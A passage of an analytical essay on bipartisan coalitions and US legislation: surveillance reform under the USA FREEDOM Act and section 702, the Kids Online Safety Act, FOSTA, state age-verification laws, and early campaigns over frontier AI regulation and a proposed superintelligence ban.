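Leahy wrote a tighter version in the Senate and won back most of the groups, but in November 2014 the bill fell two votes short of the 60 it needed to proceed. A federal appeals court helped the reformers in May 2015 by ruling that section 215 had never authorised bulk collection. It also helped that section 215 was due to expire on 1 June. The Senate missed that deadline, and Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act the next day.

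The final definition, in the *USA FREEDOM Act of 2015*, is longer than either of the earlier ones. A term must identify something specific, and the government must use it to limit the request "to the greatest extent reasonably practicable". The Act also lists terms that are too broad.

| Version | Definition of a "specific selection term" | Is a phone company's name enough? | Is an area code enough? |
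|---|---|---|---|
| Committees, early May 2014 | A term that "uniquely" describes a person, entity or account | Arguably, since a company is an entity | No |
| House, 22 May 2014 | A "discrete term, such as" one identifying a person, entity, account, address or device | Arguably | Arguably |
| Final Act, June 2015 | A term that identifies a person, account, address, personal device or "any other specific identifier" | No, unless the company is itself under investigation | No |

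The committees' version, which the groups had been defending, also had a gap. A phone company is an entity, and its name describes it uniquely, so the name could have been read as a permitted term. A judge might have rejected that reading because the section's heading prohibited bulk collection, but the secret court had already accepted that every phone call in the country was relevant to terrorism. Dropping "entity" from the list would not have been enough, because FISA's definition of a "person" includes corporations. The Act closed the gap by expressly excluding whole providers. For daily phone records, it also requires a term that identifies an individual, an account or a personal device.

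The exclusions closely match the warnings of May 2014. New America had mentioned zip codes, area codes and providers, and the Act rules out all of them unless the government combines them with something more specific. Others also noticed the problem, but the final text would probably have been looser without a public list of ways the House version could fail.

Some reformers still thought the Act was too weak. Amash voted against it, and EFF withdrew its support after the appeals court's ruling because it thought Congress should now go further.

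### What the narrower programme found

Under the 2015 Act, the phone companies kept the records, and the government had to show a reasonable suspicion that a search term, such as a phone number, was connected with international terrorism. The companies then supplied the call records for that number and for every number it had been in contact with.

This second step made the programme much larger than the word "specific" suggests. The NSA received more than 151 million records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, according to PCLOB's 2020 review. The totals include duplicates and numbers that businesses use for marketing. The 2018 records covered more than 19 million different phone numbers, although the government reported only 11 targets that year. A target who calls 100 numbers, each of which has called another 100, brings in about 10,000 numbers, and a busy company number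 could bring in far more.

The board also found that the programme cost about $100 million over four years and led to 15 intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI information it did not already have. The FBI looked into one person and took no further action, and opened one foreign intelligence investigation.

In 2018 the NSA deleted all the records it had collected under the Act because phone companies had sent it some it had no right to receive. It stopped using the programme early in 2019, and the legal authority expired in March 2020. The older, unrestricted programme had also found little, so the poor results don't prove that the definition was badly written. But the definition limited only where a search could start, and the size of the collection also depended on how many steps analysts could take from there.

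### The warrant votes

The USA FREEDOM bill of October 2013 had also required a warrant to search section 702 data for Americans' messages. The sponsors dropped this requirement from the May 2014 compromise, so its supporters pursued it separately.

In June 2014 Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, and Lofgren won a House vote of 293 to 123 to attach the measure to the defence spending bill, but House and Senate negotiators removed it from the final law. The House voted for it again in 2015, by 255 to 174, and negotiators removed it again. In June 2016, days after a gunman who had pledged allegiance to the Islamic State killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub, the House rejected it by 222 to 198.

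In January 2018 Congress renewed section 702 for six years. An Amash amendment that would have required a warrant failed 183 to 233. The renewal included a limited warrant rule, which applied only when FBI agents read the results of searches in certain criminal investigations unrelated to national security. The rule specified the judge and the standard of proof, but its coverage was so narrow that it had little effect. By 2023 the FBI had not obtained a single order under it.

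The next deadline came in April 2024. Nineteen Republicans joined Democrats to stop the House from debating a renewal without a warrant amendment, and Trump urged members to "KILL FISA". The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, then shortened the renewal from five years to two and allowed a vote on an amendment from Biggs, Jayapal and others. It would have required a judge to find probable cause before the government searched for an American's messages, except in emergencies, when the person consented, or when the search used technical signatures of known malware.

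On 12 April the House split 212 to 212 on the amendment, which failed because of the tie. The supporters were 128 Republicans and 84 Democrats, and Johnson voted against it. The renewal passed without the amendment.

The 2024 law instead strengthened the FBI's internal controls. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), an agent needs approval from a supervisor or lawyer to search for an American, and from the bureau's deputy director if the person is a politician or journalist. The law bans most searches that look only for evidence of a crime. But it also expanded the programme's collection to cover foreign drug trafficking and more kinds of companies. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) put the number of reforms at 56, a count that does not reflect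 this expansion.

### The case against a warrant

The agencies' main legal argument is that they collected the messages lawfully, by targeting foreigners, and that looking through their own files is not a new search. Several courts have accepted versions of this argument. In a ruling published in January 2025, a federal judge in Brooklyn rejected it and found that the FBI's searches in one terrorism case had violated the Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. The judge still let prosecutors use the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith.

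The practical argument against a warrant requirement is stronger. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told Congress in 2023 that one would amount to a "de facto ban". Early on, agents often have only a name or an email address, and they search the database to find out whether there is anything to investigate, so they cannot show probable cause beforehand. Many of the Americans they search for are victims. In 2021, for example, the FBI made a very large number of searches while tracing an attempt by Russian hackers to break into critical infrastructure. No judge could find probable cause that the owner of a hacked network was a foreign agent.

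The Biggs amendment's exceptions for victim consent and malware signatures were meant to address this. But agents may need to search before they know who the victim is, and some attackers steal passwords without using malware.

Both sides also cite the drop in searches for Americans' data. The FBI counted 119,383 in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Defenders of the programme say the drop shows that internal controls are working and a warrant is unnecessary. Critics can answer that judges could handle about 20 searches a day, and that internal controls last only as long as the people in charge want them to. That would still be much more work than the few hundred individual surveillance orders the secret court approves in a typical year. In 2023 three of PCLOB's five members recommended court approval before the government reads what these searches find, and the other two disagreed.

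Some of the agencies' most forceful claims defend the programme as a whole. The government says more than 60% of the items in the president's daily intelligence briefing draw on section 702. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quotes the Joint Chiefs of Staff warning of greater risk to American forces. These are good reasons not to let the law expire, but a warrant rule for Americans would not change the collection of foreigners' messages.

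### Renewal in 2026

Section 702 was due to expire again on 20 April 2026. Trump, back in office, now wanted to keep it. House leaders failed to pass a five-year renewal and then the 18-month renewal he had demanded, so Congress extended it only to 30 April (Michigan Public, 2026).

On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191. The bill left out the warrant requirement, but raised the criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to write a statement about its searches for Americans' information, according to ABC News (2026). Bloomberg Government's *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries* (2026) reported that 22 Republicans voted against it and 42 Democrats voted for it. The Senate declined to take up the bill, The Washington Times (2026) reported, and Congress extended the law again, to 12 June.

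Before that date Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist who ran federal housing finance, as acting director of national intelligence. Even John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, told reporters that "we don't need a weaponized DNI" (McDaniel, 2026). On 11 June another short extension failed in the House, 198 to 218, under a procedure that required a two-thirds majority. Seven Democrats voted for it and 19 Republicans against (*House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers*, 2026). Massie, one of the 19, said Republicans would pass the bill if it included a warrant requirement.

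The section lapsed the next day. The coalition played some part in this, and EFF had just argued in *The 702 Ultimatum* (Guariglia, 2026) that Congress should let the law expire if it would not add a warrant. But the number of Republican opponents had barely changed since April, while Democratic supporters had fallen from 42 to seven. The comparison is rough because the two bills were different, but Pulte's appointment seems to explain the lapse better than the demand for a warrant does.

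The lapse did not end collection. The secret court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March, and existing orders remain valid until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, says they expire on 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order, with probable cause, for each foreign target, which is much stricter than the coalition's demand, since that concerns only Americans. Two senior Republican senators asked the administration to prepare an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

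In November the Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of section 702, wanted to renew it before the new members arrived, saying it would otherwise be "a very different 702" (Baratta 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). One plan was to add the renewal to the annual defence bill. Demand Progress and 26 other groups opposed that plan in a letter (Demand Progress 2026, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*). Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat and long-standing critic of the programme, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). In mid-November the negotiators on the defence bill had not decided whether to include the renewal.

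### Why the wording held

| Question | Amash-Conyers amendment (2013) | USA FREEDOM Act (2015) | Warrant amendment (2024) | House renewal bill (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | Phone and other records under section 215 | The same | Searches of section 702 data for Americans' messages | The same |
| What must somebody test or measure? | Whether the records concern a person under investigation | Whether a specific term limits the request | Whether there is probable cause | The FBI's written account of the search |
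| Who does it? | The secret court | The secret court | A judge | The FBI |
| What counts as passing? | A link to the subject of an investigation | No whole providers or area codes | Probable cause, or an exception | Internal approval |
| What happens on failure? | No money to carry out the order | No order | No search | Criminal penalties for abuse |

The partners took the warrant rule from existing law. The Fourth Amendment requires probable cause for a warrant, and judges have applied that standard for two centuries. A progressive lawyer and a Tea Party activist could therefore ask for "a warrant" and mean the same thing. Campaigns about reactors or food have no similarly established standard for judging whether their demands have been met.

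The partners also had reason to distrust any weaker rule, because internal approval leaves the decision to officials appointed by a president whom half of the coalition opposes. In theory, such mutual suspicion may help a broad coalition, and it seems to have done so here. Politicians were less consistent than the campaign groups. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 126 Democrats voted against the warrant. Two years later, with Trump in office, only 22 Republicans opposed a renewal without one.

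Expert staff mattered most when the text was changing quickly. Lawyers at the ACLU, EFF and similar groups could compare drafts within days and explain what "such as" would allow. Americans for Prosperity and FreedomWorks did not need the same expertise as long as they trusted the lawyers' analysis. But the ACLU would have asked for a warrant without any conservative allies, so the case is better evidence that a broad coalition can keep an exact demand than that it can create one.

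### Who loosened it

A coalition's demand can weaken at two stages. When the partners draft it, they may accept vaguer wording to stay together, and the evidence of this is a vague text that they all sign. In later bargaining, outsiders who control votes or a veto may change a text that was exact, and some of the partners object.

Later bargaining weakened the 2014 definition. Both committees had approved the exact version, but the White House asked for the looser one, and the groups publicly refused to support it. Negotiators also removed the warrant demand from that year's defence spending law. In May 2020 a Senate amendment that would have required a warrant for Americans' internet browsing records fell one vote short of the 60 it needed. House negotiators then wrote a narrower version, Wyden withdrew his support, and the bill collapsed.

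Outside pressure can also divide the partners. In the 2014 compromise, the sponsors dropped the warrant requirement for section 702, and most groups went along to end the bulk collection of phone records. Conyers then accepted the looser definition and Amash did not. Both still wanted the same rule, but they disagreed about whether a weaker law was better than none.

The House passed the bill by a wide margin despite the groups' refusal in May 2014. Refusing was more useful when section 215 was about to expire in 2015, because defenders of the programme needed a new law and had to offer something to get it. The opponents of cloning and the critics of GM food had no such deadline, and when their talks failed, the makers of those technologies carried on.

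## Children's safety online: agreement on the goal, dispute over the harm

Like the surveillance coalition's demand for a warrant, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) relies on an old legal idea, in this case the "duty of care". In negligence law, a shopkeeper or a carmaker must take reasonable care not to injure people, and a jury decides afterwards whether a defendant was careful enough. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want to place a similar duty on the apps and websites that children use. Juries are used to judging wet floors and faulty brakes, but it is much harder to say when an app has caused a teenager's depression, or whether a post about gender identity endangers a child or helps one. KOSA's supporters have never agreed on such questions, and by mid-November 2026 the bill had not become law.

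### The first version

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal Facebook research on teenagers. In one survey, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Frances Haugen, the former employee who leaked the documents, then testified to the Senate. Child safety became a leading theme in proposals to regulate technology companies, according to the legal site Lawfare, and 13 states passed 23 laws on it in 2023.

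The original federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2022), required platforms to act in the "best interests" of users aged 16 or younger. They had to prevent and reduce harm from "materials on, or engagement with, the platform". The bill listed six groups of examples:

- promotion of self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drug abuse
- use that resembles addiction
- physical harm, bullying and harassment
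- sexual exploitation
- marketing of products that minors may not buy, such as tobacco and alcohol
- predatory or deceptive marketing

The list was open-ended because the word "including" came before it and its first item also covered "other matters" that put a minor's physical or mental health at risk. The bill applied to any commercial app or online service that minors were reasonably likely to use, which could have included a recipe site as well as TikTok. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and any state attorney general could enforce it.

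Other parts of the bill were much more specific. They required platforms to give minors the strongest safety settings by default and let them limit autoplay and notifications. Each platform would have had a yearly outside audit, followed by a public report giving the median time minors spent on it in each of four age bands. Approved researchers would have had access to the companies' data.

The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA in 2022. *Kids Online Safety Act Could Do More Harm Than Good* (2022), from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, warned that minors might have to prove their age and might find it harder to get information about problems they faced.

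### Two readings of "harm"

Many of the bill's supporters attribute the harm to features of the product, such as endless feeds, midnight notifications and settings that let strangers message a child. Parents whose children have died are among the most persistent campaigners. Maurine Molak, whose 16-year-old son killed himself after cyberbullying, has travelled from Texas to Washington more than 20 times to press for the bill.

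Some conservative supporters also see harm in particular ideas. In May 2023 the Heritage Foundation, which had helped defeat the Clinch River reactor forty years earlier, wrote on social media that keeping "trans content" away from children was protecting them. In a video that circulated that September, Blackburn named protecting children from "the transgender in this culture" as a conservative priority and also spoke about KOSA. Her staff said she had been discussing two separate subjects.

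Under the bill's 2022 text, a state attorney general who believed that posts about gender transition make teenagers depressed could have sued a platform for showing them, and one with the opposite politics could have sued over posts telling gay teenagers that they were sinful. LGBT groups expected that platforms would delete anything that might lead to a lawsuit, including advice that some young people cannot get at home. In November 2022, more than 90 organisations, including the ACLU and EFF, wrote to Senate leaders opposing the bill.

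Supporters could therefore sign the same text without agreeing on what it prohibited, as in the hypothetical campaign for "safe" batteries. Opponents soon exposed the disagreement by reading the text closely and warning one side of the coalition about the other.

### The rewrite of February 2024

The sponsors narrowed the duty in stages. In December 2022 the U.S. Senate text referred to "reasonable measures" in a platform's design and operation, and covered mental disorders "consistent with evidence-based medical information". In February 2024 they made a larger change by limiting the duty to design features.

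The 2024 substitute for the U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act*, which replaced the whole bill, required platforms to use "reasonable care in the creation and implementation of any design feature". It defined a design feature as anything that would encourage minors to use the platform more often, for longer or more actively. Its examples were infinite scrolling, autoplay, rewards for time spent, notifications, personalised recommendations, in-game purchases and filters that change a person's appearance. The words "not limited to" left this list open, as "such as" had done for the list of search terms in the 2014 surveillance bill.

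The bill now limited the harms to a fixed list. The mental health conditions on it were anxiety, depression, eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behaviour, and the bill took its definition of a disorder from the standard American psychiatric manual. Platforms did not have to stop a minor from "deliberately and independently" searching for something. The bill covered social media, online games, messaging apps and video streaming, and exempted email, schools, libraries, non-profit organisations and most news sites.

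The sponsors also took enforcement of the duty away from state attorneys general and left it to the FTC, which a Democrat then chaired. States could still enforce the bill's more specific rules, such as those on safety settings. Soon afterwards several national LGBT organisations, including GLAAD, the Human Rights Campaign and the Trevor Project, told Blumenthal that they would no longer oppose the bill, though they did not endorse it. Their main fear had been a hostile attorney general in a conservative state, which the new text addressed.

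The ACLU, EFF and other civil-liberties groups remained opposed, mainly because they doubted that anyone could separate design from content. The list of design features includes recommendation systems, which choose posts. If a system showed a girl a hundred videos about extreme dieting and she developed an eating disorder, the FTC could call this a design failure, but the company's obvious remedy would be to show fewer videos about dieting. A cautious company might remove videos about healthy eating as well. The groups also thought that the FTC's view of harm could change with the president.

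Supporters reasonably answered that a company can change how a feed works without judging what is in it, for example by turning off autoplay or showing posts chronologically instead of ranking them. Tech Policy Press' *KOSA's Path Forward* argued for building the bill around this distinction between a feed's design and its content. The argument is strongest for autoplay and notifications and weakest for recommendations, which critics care about most.

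Critics also raised privacy objections. The 2024 text only ordered a study of age verification, but it held platforms responsible for minors whose age they should have known from the circumstances. That liability gave companies a reason to check everyone's age. The American Action Forum's *KOSA Updates Seek To Address Critics' Concerns* (2024) accepted that the duty was narrower but still found significant risks to speech and privacy.

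On 30 July 2024 the Senate passed KOSA 91 to 3, together with a bill on children's privacy. Ron Wyden, the Democrat who had fought the surveillance laws, voted against it with the Republicans Rand Paul of Kentucky and Mike Lee of Utah. Wyden and Paul objected to the same clause. Wyden feared that a future administration would use it to press companies to remove material about gay and transgender people and reproductive health. Paul asked whether it would make platforms hide news about climate change, since that news makes many young people anxious.

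### What the House took out

A House committee approved its own version, which kept a duty of care, in September 2024. But Speaker Mike Johnson thought the Senate bill might violate free speech and never held a floor vote. That December the sponsors agreed with the social network X on further changes, including a clause that barred the government from enforcing the bill based on users' viewpoints. Johnson did not change his mind, and the bill expired when that Congress ended.

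The House tried a different approach in 2026. On 5 March, a House committee approved the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act along party lines, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kids Online Safety Bills Hit Hurdles in Congress* (2026). The package combined 12 measures, including rules for AI chatbots, and its version of KOSA had no duty of care. Brett Guthrie, the committee's Republican chairman, and Frank Pallone, its senior Democrat, then negotiated a text that both parties could support. House leaders changed or removed the most polarising parts of earlier versions to reach that agreement, according to *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The House passed the package by 267 to 117 on 29 June.

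Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) reports that the House bill would require "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and financial deception. It leaves out eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety, which are in the Senate bill. Nearly everyone in either party would call the items in the House bill harmful, and many of them are already crimes. The House resolved the dispute by dropping the harms that the coalition's members could not agree on.

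The negotiators moved towards the Senate on other points. They let states pass stricter laws, which bereaved parents had lobbied for, and agreed that platforms should be responsible for what they ought to know about a user's age. But Blackburn called the House version "toothless", according to The Record's *Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*. Biometric Update's *House Republicans gut KOSA as they advance new child safety bill* noted that 40 attorneys general of states and territories, from both parties, had backed the Senate version in February. The technology industry disliked both bills but preferred the House's, partly because companies already knew how to comply with a rule requiring reasonable policies.

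The Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA again by voice vote on 5 August 2026. By then the bill had 75 cosponsors (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*), and more than 240 organisations had endorsed it, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's office (*Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage of Bipartisan Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, proposed requiring platforms to report how much free advertising they gave to mental health services, but withdrew the proposal when committee leaders asked for a bill without additions (Liu, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, 2026).

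The worry about the meaning of harm had also returned. The 2024 edit had moved decisions about harm from officials whom part of the coalition distrusted to the FTC, whose control changes with the presidency. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, leaving only Republicans in charge of the agency that had reassured LGBT groups in 2024. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat on the committee, said the bill "could be weaponized against LGBTQ+ young people" and that the FTC was already targeting transgender children (Senator Edward Markey's office, *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA*, 2026).

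By late August the Senate had not scheduled a vote. The White House and Blackburn had been discussing a deal to pair KOSA with federal preemption of some state AI laws, but it met resistance (Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated*, 2026). In October lawmakers still had no consensus, and Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, hoped to put a minimum age for social media into any compromise (Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck*, 2026). In mid-November the Senate's annual defence bill contained a different child safety measure, by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. It addressed a harm that the left and right do not dispute. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) described it as a bill to let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that knowingly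 or recklessly helped it happen.

### More exact, or only narrower?

The edits to KOSA made parts of the bill more exact. The 2024 text exempts library websites but probably not games with in-app purchases. The yearly audit applies to social platforms with more than 10 million monthly American users. Platforms of that size must answer a report of harm within 10 days, and smaller ones within 21. The 2025 text counts anxiety and depression as harms only if a doctor could diagnose them and they are related to compulsive use.

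The rewrite mostly narrowed the demand and changed the duty itself less. The U.S. Senate's *KOSA 2025* kept the broad definition of a design feature, and no version has stated what "reasonable care" requires for any of the features. Under the 2024 text, the FTC would have 18 months to publish guidance, which would not bind the agency. A company could not run a test to find out in advance whether its feed was lawful. John Perrino of the Internet Society, who has followed the bill for five years without taking a side, told The Record that the difficulty is who decides what is reasonable, since that can change with each administration.

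Research on teenagers' mental health limits how much more exact the duty could become. An auditor can measure how long teenagers scroll, but not whether scrolling gave a particular teenager an anxiety disorder. The US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory cited a study in which adolescents who spent more than three hours a day on social media had about twice the risk of symptoms of depression and anxiety, but unhappiness may also lead teenagers to spend more time online. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. A study of Facebook's gradual spread through American colleges from 2004 to 2006 gives better evidence of cause. It found that students' mental health got worse when the site arrived, but those students were young adults using an early, much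 simpler version of the site. A National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population, although it may harm some and help others.

A lawsuit brought by attorneys general from both parties produced a more exact text. In August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay 47 states and several territories up to $18 billion and to change how teenagers use its platforms. The settlement still needed a federal court's approval that month. Roll Call's *Kids law needed beyond Meta settlement, backers say* (2026) described the terms.

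| Question | KOSA (2022) | KOSA (2024 substitute) | Proposed Meta settlement (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | Nearly any commercial online service that minors are likely to use | Social media, games, messaging and streaming, with exemptions | Teenagers' accounts on Facebook and Instagram in the settling states |
| What must somebody test or measure? | Foreseeable risks to minors | The same, on social platforms with over 10 million monthly US users | Users' ages, and the time that teenagers spend |
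| Who does it? | An outside auditor each year | An outside auditor each year | Meta, with yearly outside testing of its age checks |
| What counts as passing? | Acting in minors' "best interests" | "Reasonable care" in design | Two hours a day at most, a restricted mode from midnight to 6 a.m., and no push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| What happens on failure? | Action by the FTC or a state | Action by the FTC | The court can enforce the terms |

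A supervising parent can change the settlement's default limits. The limits avoid the coalition's dispute over harm because they don't mention it. A conservative who worries about what children read and a progressive who worries about addictive design can both accept a two-hour limit. The attorneys general were also dealing with only one defendant, which needed to know exactly what it was agreeing to do.

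The numbers in the settlement are easy to check, but nobody has shown that a two-hour limit prevents depression. A teenager who reaches the limit can also switch to TikTok. About $5.3 billion of Meta's payment depends on whether TikTok, Snap and YouTube limit teenagers' use and reach settlements of their own. Blackburn and Blumenthal welcomed the design changes as a first step and said Congress should still pass KOSA so that the safeguards would apply to every company.

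The settlement followed two jury verdicts earlier in 2026, in New Mexico and California, in cases over harm to young users. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Meta and YouTube were appealing and that Blumenthal thought KOSA would write the same kind of liability into law. If the verdicts stand, courts may gradually give "reasonable care" online the detail that the bill lacks, as they did for cars and factories.

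### The sex trafficking law of 2018

Blumenthal had already helped pass one law on online harm with conservative partners. Victims of child sex trafficking had sued Backpage, a classified advertising site where traffickers had advertised them. Courts dismissed key cases under section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Blumenthal and Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, wrote a Senate bill to remove that protection in trafficking cases. Anti-trafficking groups from the left and religious conservatives supported it.

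The House then combined the idea with a new crime from a bill by Ann Wagner, a Missouri Republican. The result, known as FOSTA, made it a crime to run a website with the intent "to promote or facilitate the prostitution of another person", punishable by up to ten years in prison. This went well beyond trafficking, which involves children, force, fraud or coercion. The House passed the bill by 388 to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2, with Wyden and Paul voting against it. President Trump signed it on 11 April 2018.

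GAO reported in June 2021 that, as of that March, prosecutors had charged the new crime created by FOSTA in one case, against the owner of a site that had tried to replace Backpage. Justice Department officials explained that the law was fairly new and that prosecutors were already winning cases with older laws, such as those on racketeering and money laundering. They had seized Backpage under a 1961 law five days before Trump signed FOSTA. GAO also found that investigations had become harder because the remaining sites had moved abroad and used more complicated payment systems. Prosecutors did not seem to need the power that Congress had approved almost unanimously, though three years is a short time for judging a criminal law, and a law can deter people without many prosecutions.

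FOSTA had its larger effect on websites that nobody prosecuted. Two days after the Senate vote, Craigslist closed its personal advertisements, saying it could not take the risk. Sex workers' groups said their members lost the sites where they had screened clients and warned one another about violent ones. In 2023, five years after the sites had made their decisions, a federal appeals court upheld the law, reading "promote or facilitate" narrowly, as something close to aiding a crime.

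Critics of KOSA cite Craigslist's removal of its personal advertisements after FOSTA as evidence that platforms will remove lawful material when a law is vague. The comparison is partly fair. FOSTA threatened website owners with prison and let victims and states sue, whereas KOSA would impose civil penalties through one agency. Craigslist could also drop its personal advertisements with little loss, while Instagram would lose a great deal by turning away teenagers. But both laws leave companies to guess how broadly officials will interpret general terms, and companies guess cautiously.

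### Age checks for pornography

States have set more exact requirements for pornography sites. Louisiana passed the first of the recent age-checking laws in 2022, and more than 20 other states had similar laws by the middle of 2025. Many passed with large majorities from both parties. The Texas law of 2023 covers commercial websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. These sites must check that each visitor is at least 18, using either official identification or a "commercially reasonable" method based on data such as mortgage or employment records. They may not keep the identifying information. Violations carry penalties of up to $10,000 a day, and up to $250,000 more if a minor gets in.

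This answers most of the five questions, though the law does not specify how to measure a third of a website or how often a checking method may fail. The law is precise partly because the Supreme Court had approved a legal category of material that is obscene for minors, in a 1968 case about magazine sales. Texas legislators could use that category without proving how pornography affects teenagers. KOSA's sponsors had no comparable legal category for depression or compulsive scrolling.

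An association of pornography producers challenged the Texas law, and the Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three on 27 June 2025. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a state may keep such material from children and that requiring proof of age is an ordinary way to do so, as it is for alcohol. He concluded that the law burdened adults only incidentally and so did not have to pass the strictest constitutional test. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the law did have to pass that test, because adults have a right to see this material and the law makes them identify themselves first. She accepted that the law might pass it.

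The ruling gives less support to laws that require age checks for social media, where most of the material is lawful for children too. Courts have blocked several of these laws. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce one while a challenge continued, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

Age checks have turned out to be easy to avoid. David Lang, Zeve Sanderson and colleagues compared Google searches in states with and without the pornography laws. Three months after a law took effect, searches had fallen by 51% for the largest site that complied and risen by 48% for the largest site that didn't. Searches for virtual private networks, which can make a visitor seem to be in another state, had risen by 24%. Searches are a rough guide to what people watched, and the researchers could not separate teenagers from adults. Some younger children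 may well see less pornography because of the laws, since they are less likely to use such workarounds. But the figures suggest that many users moved to sites that ignore the law, some of which do less to remove illegal videos.

The coalition behind these laws has been less solid in Congress. The Senate Commerce Committee considered a federal version, the SCREEN Act, on the same day as KOSA. The vote was 15 to 13 along party lines, and the committee will have to vote again because too few senators were present.

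## Frontier AI: what the left-right coalitions asked for

Some of the politicians and bereaved parents who campaigned for KOSA have also joined an alliance for stricter rules on AI. The partners first came together in 2025 to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws. Much of what the alliance now wants is safety testing before use, similar to what critics of GM food wanted in the 1990s. For AI, pre-deployment testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its developer releases it or puts it to use. The demand matters most for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time.

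### The ban on state laws

In 2025 the House passed President Trump's main budget bill with a clause that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and then said she had not known the clause was there. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes an opposition that included left-wing senators such as Bernie Sanders and Edward Markey, union leaders, religious conservatives, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and the host of the *War Room* podcast. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that the clause would undo a child protection law her legislature had just passed. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders opposing the clause.

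Republicans had enough Senate seats to pass the budget without Democratic votes, but Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin rebelled. Ted Cruz of Texas, who strongly backed the clause, then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, KOSA's Republican sponsor. The compromise would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws. Bannon and others protested to Blackburn's office, and the deal fell apart. Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, proposed deleting the clause, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025.

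The margin exaggerates how much the senators agreed, because some who had wanted the clause, including Cruz, also voted to delete it once it was clear that it would fail. "I still think we'll get there," Cruz said later, according to Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat*. The ban was back under discussion by November, as Weigel reported in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (2025). In December Trump signed an executive order against state AI rules that his administration considered too burdensome.

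Paxton wanted light regulation with protections for children, while Sanders wanted much stricter control of the industry. They could agree that states should stay free to pass AI laws because neither had to accept the other's idea of a good law. Environmentalists and budget conservatives could agree to end the Clinch River reactor for much the same reason. The campaign made no technical demand.

### A prohibition until scientists agree

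In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan.

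As with human cloning, people supported the same ban for different reasons. Joe Allen, a *War Room* contributor, told Woolf that building something greater than the human mind was among "the most blasphemous endeavors". Brendan Steinhauser, a conservative strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thought concern about "man's place in the cosmos" explained much of the feeling on the right. Progressives spoke more about jobs and the power of a few companies.

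Under the statement, nobody could build the system without a consensus, but it was much less clear how anyone would know that a consensus existed, and it named no one to decide. California's nuclear waste law of 1976 took a similar form but gave that judgment to the state's Energy Commission. The statement also gave no way to tell whether a model in training was on course to become superintelligent, which a regulator would need to know before the model was finished.

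### Thirty-three principles

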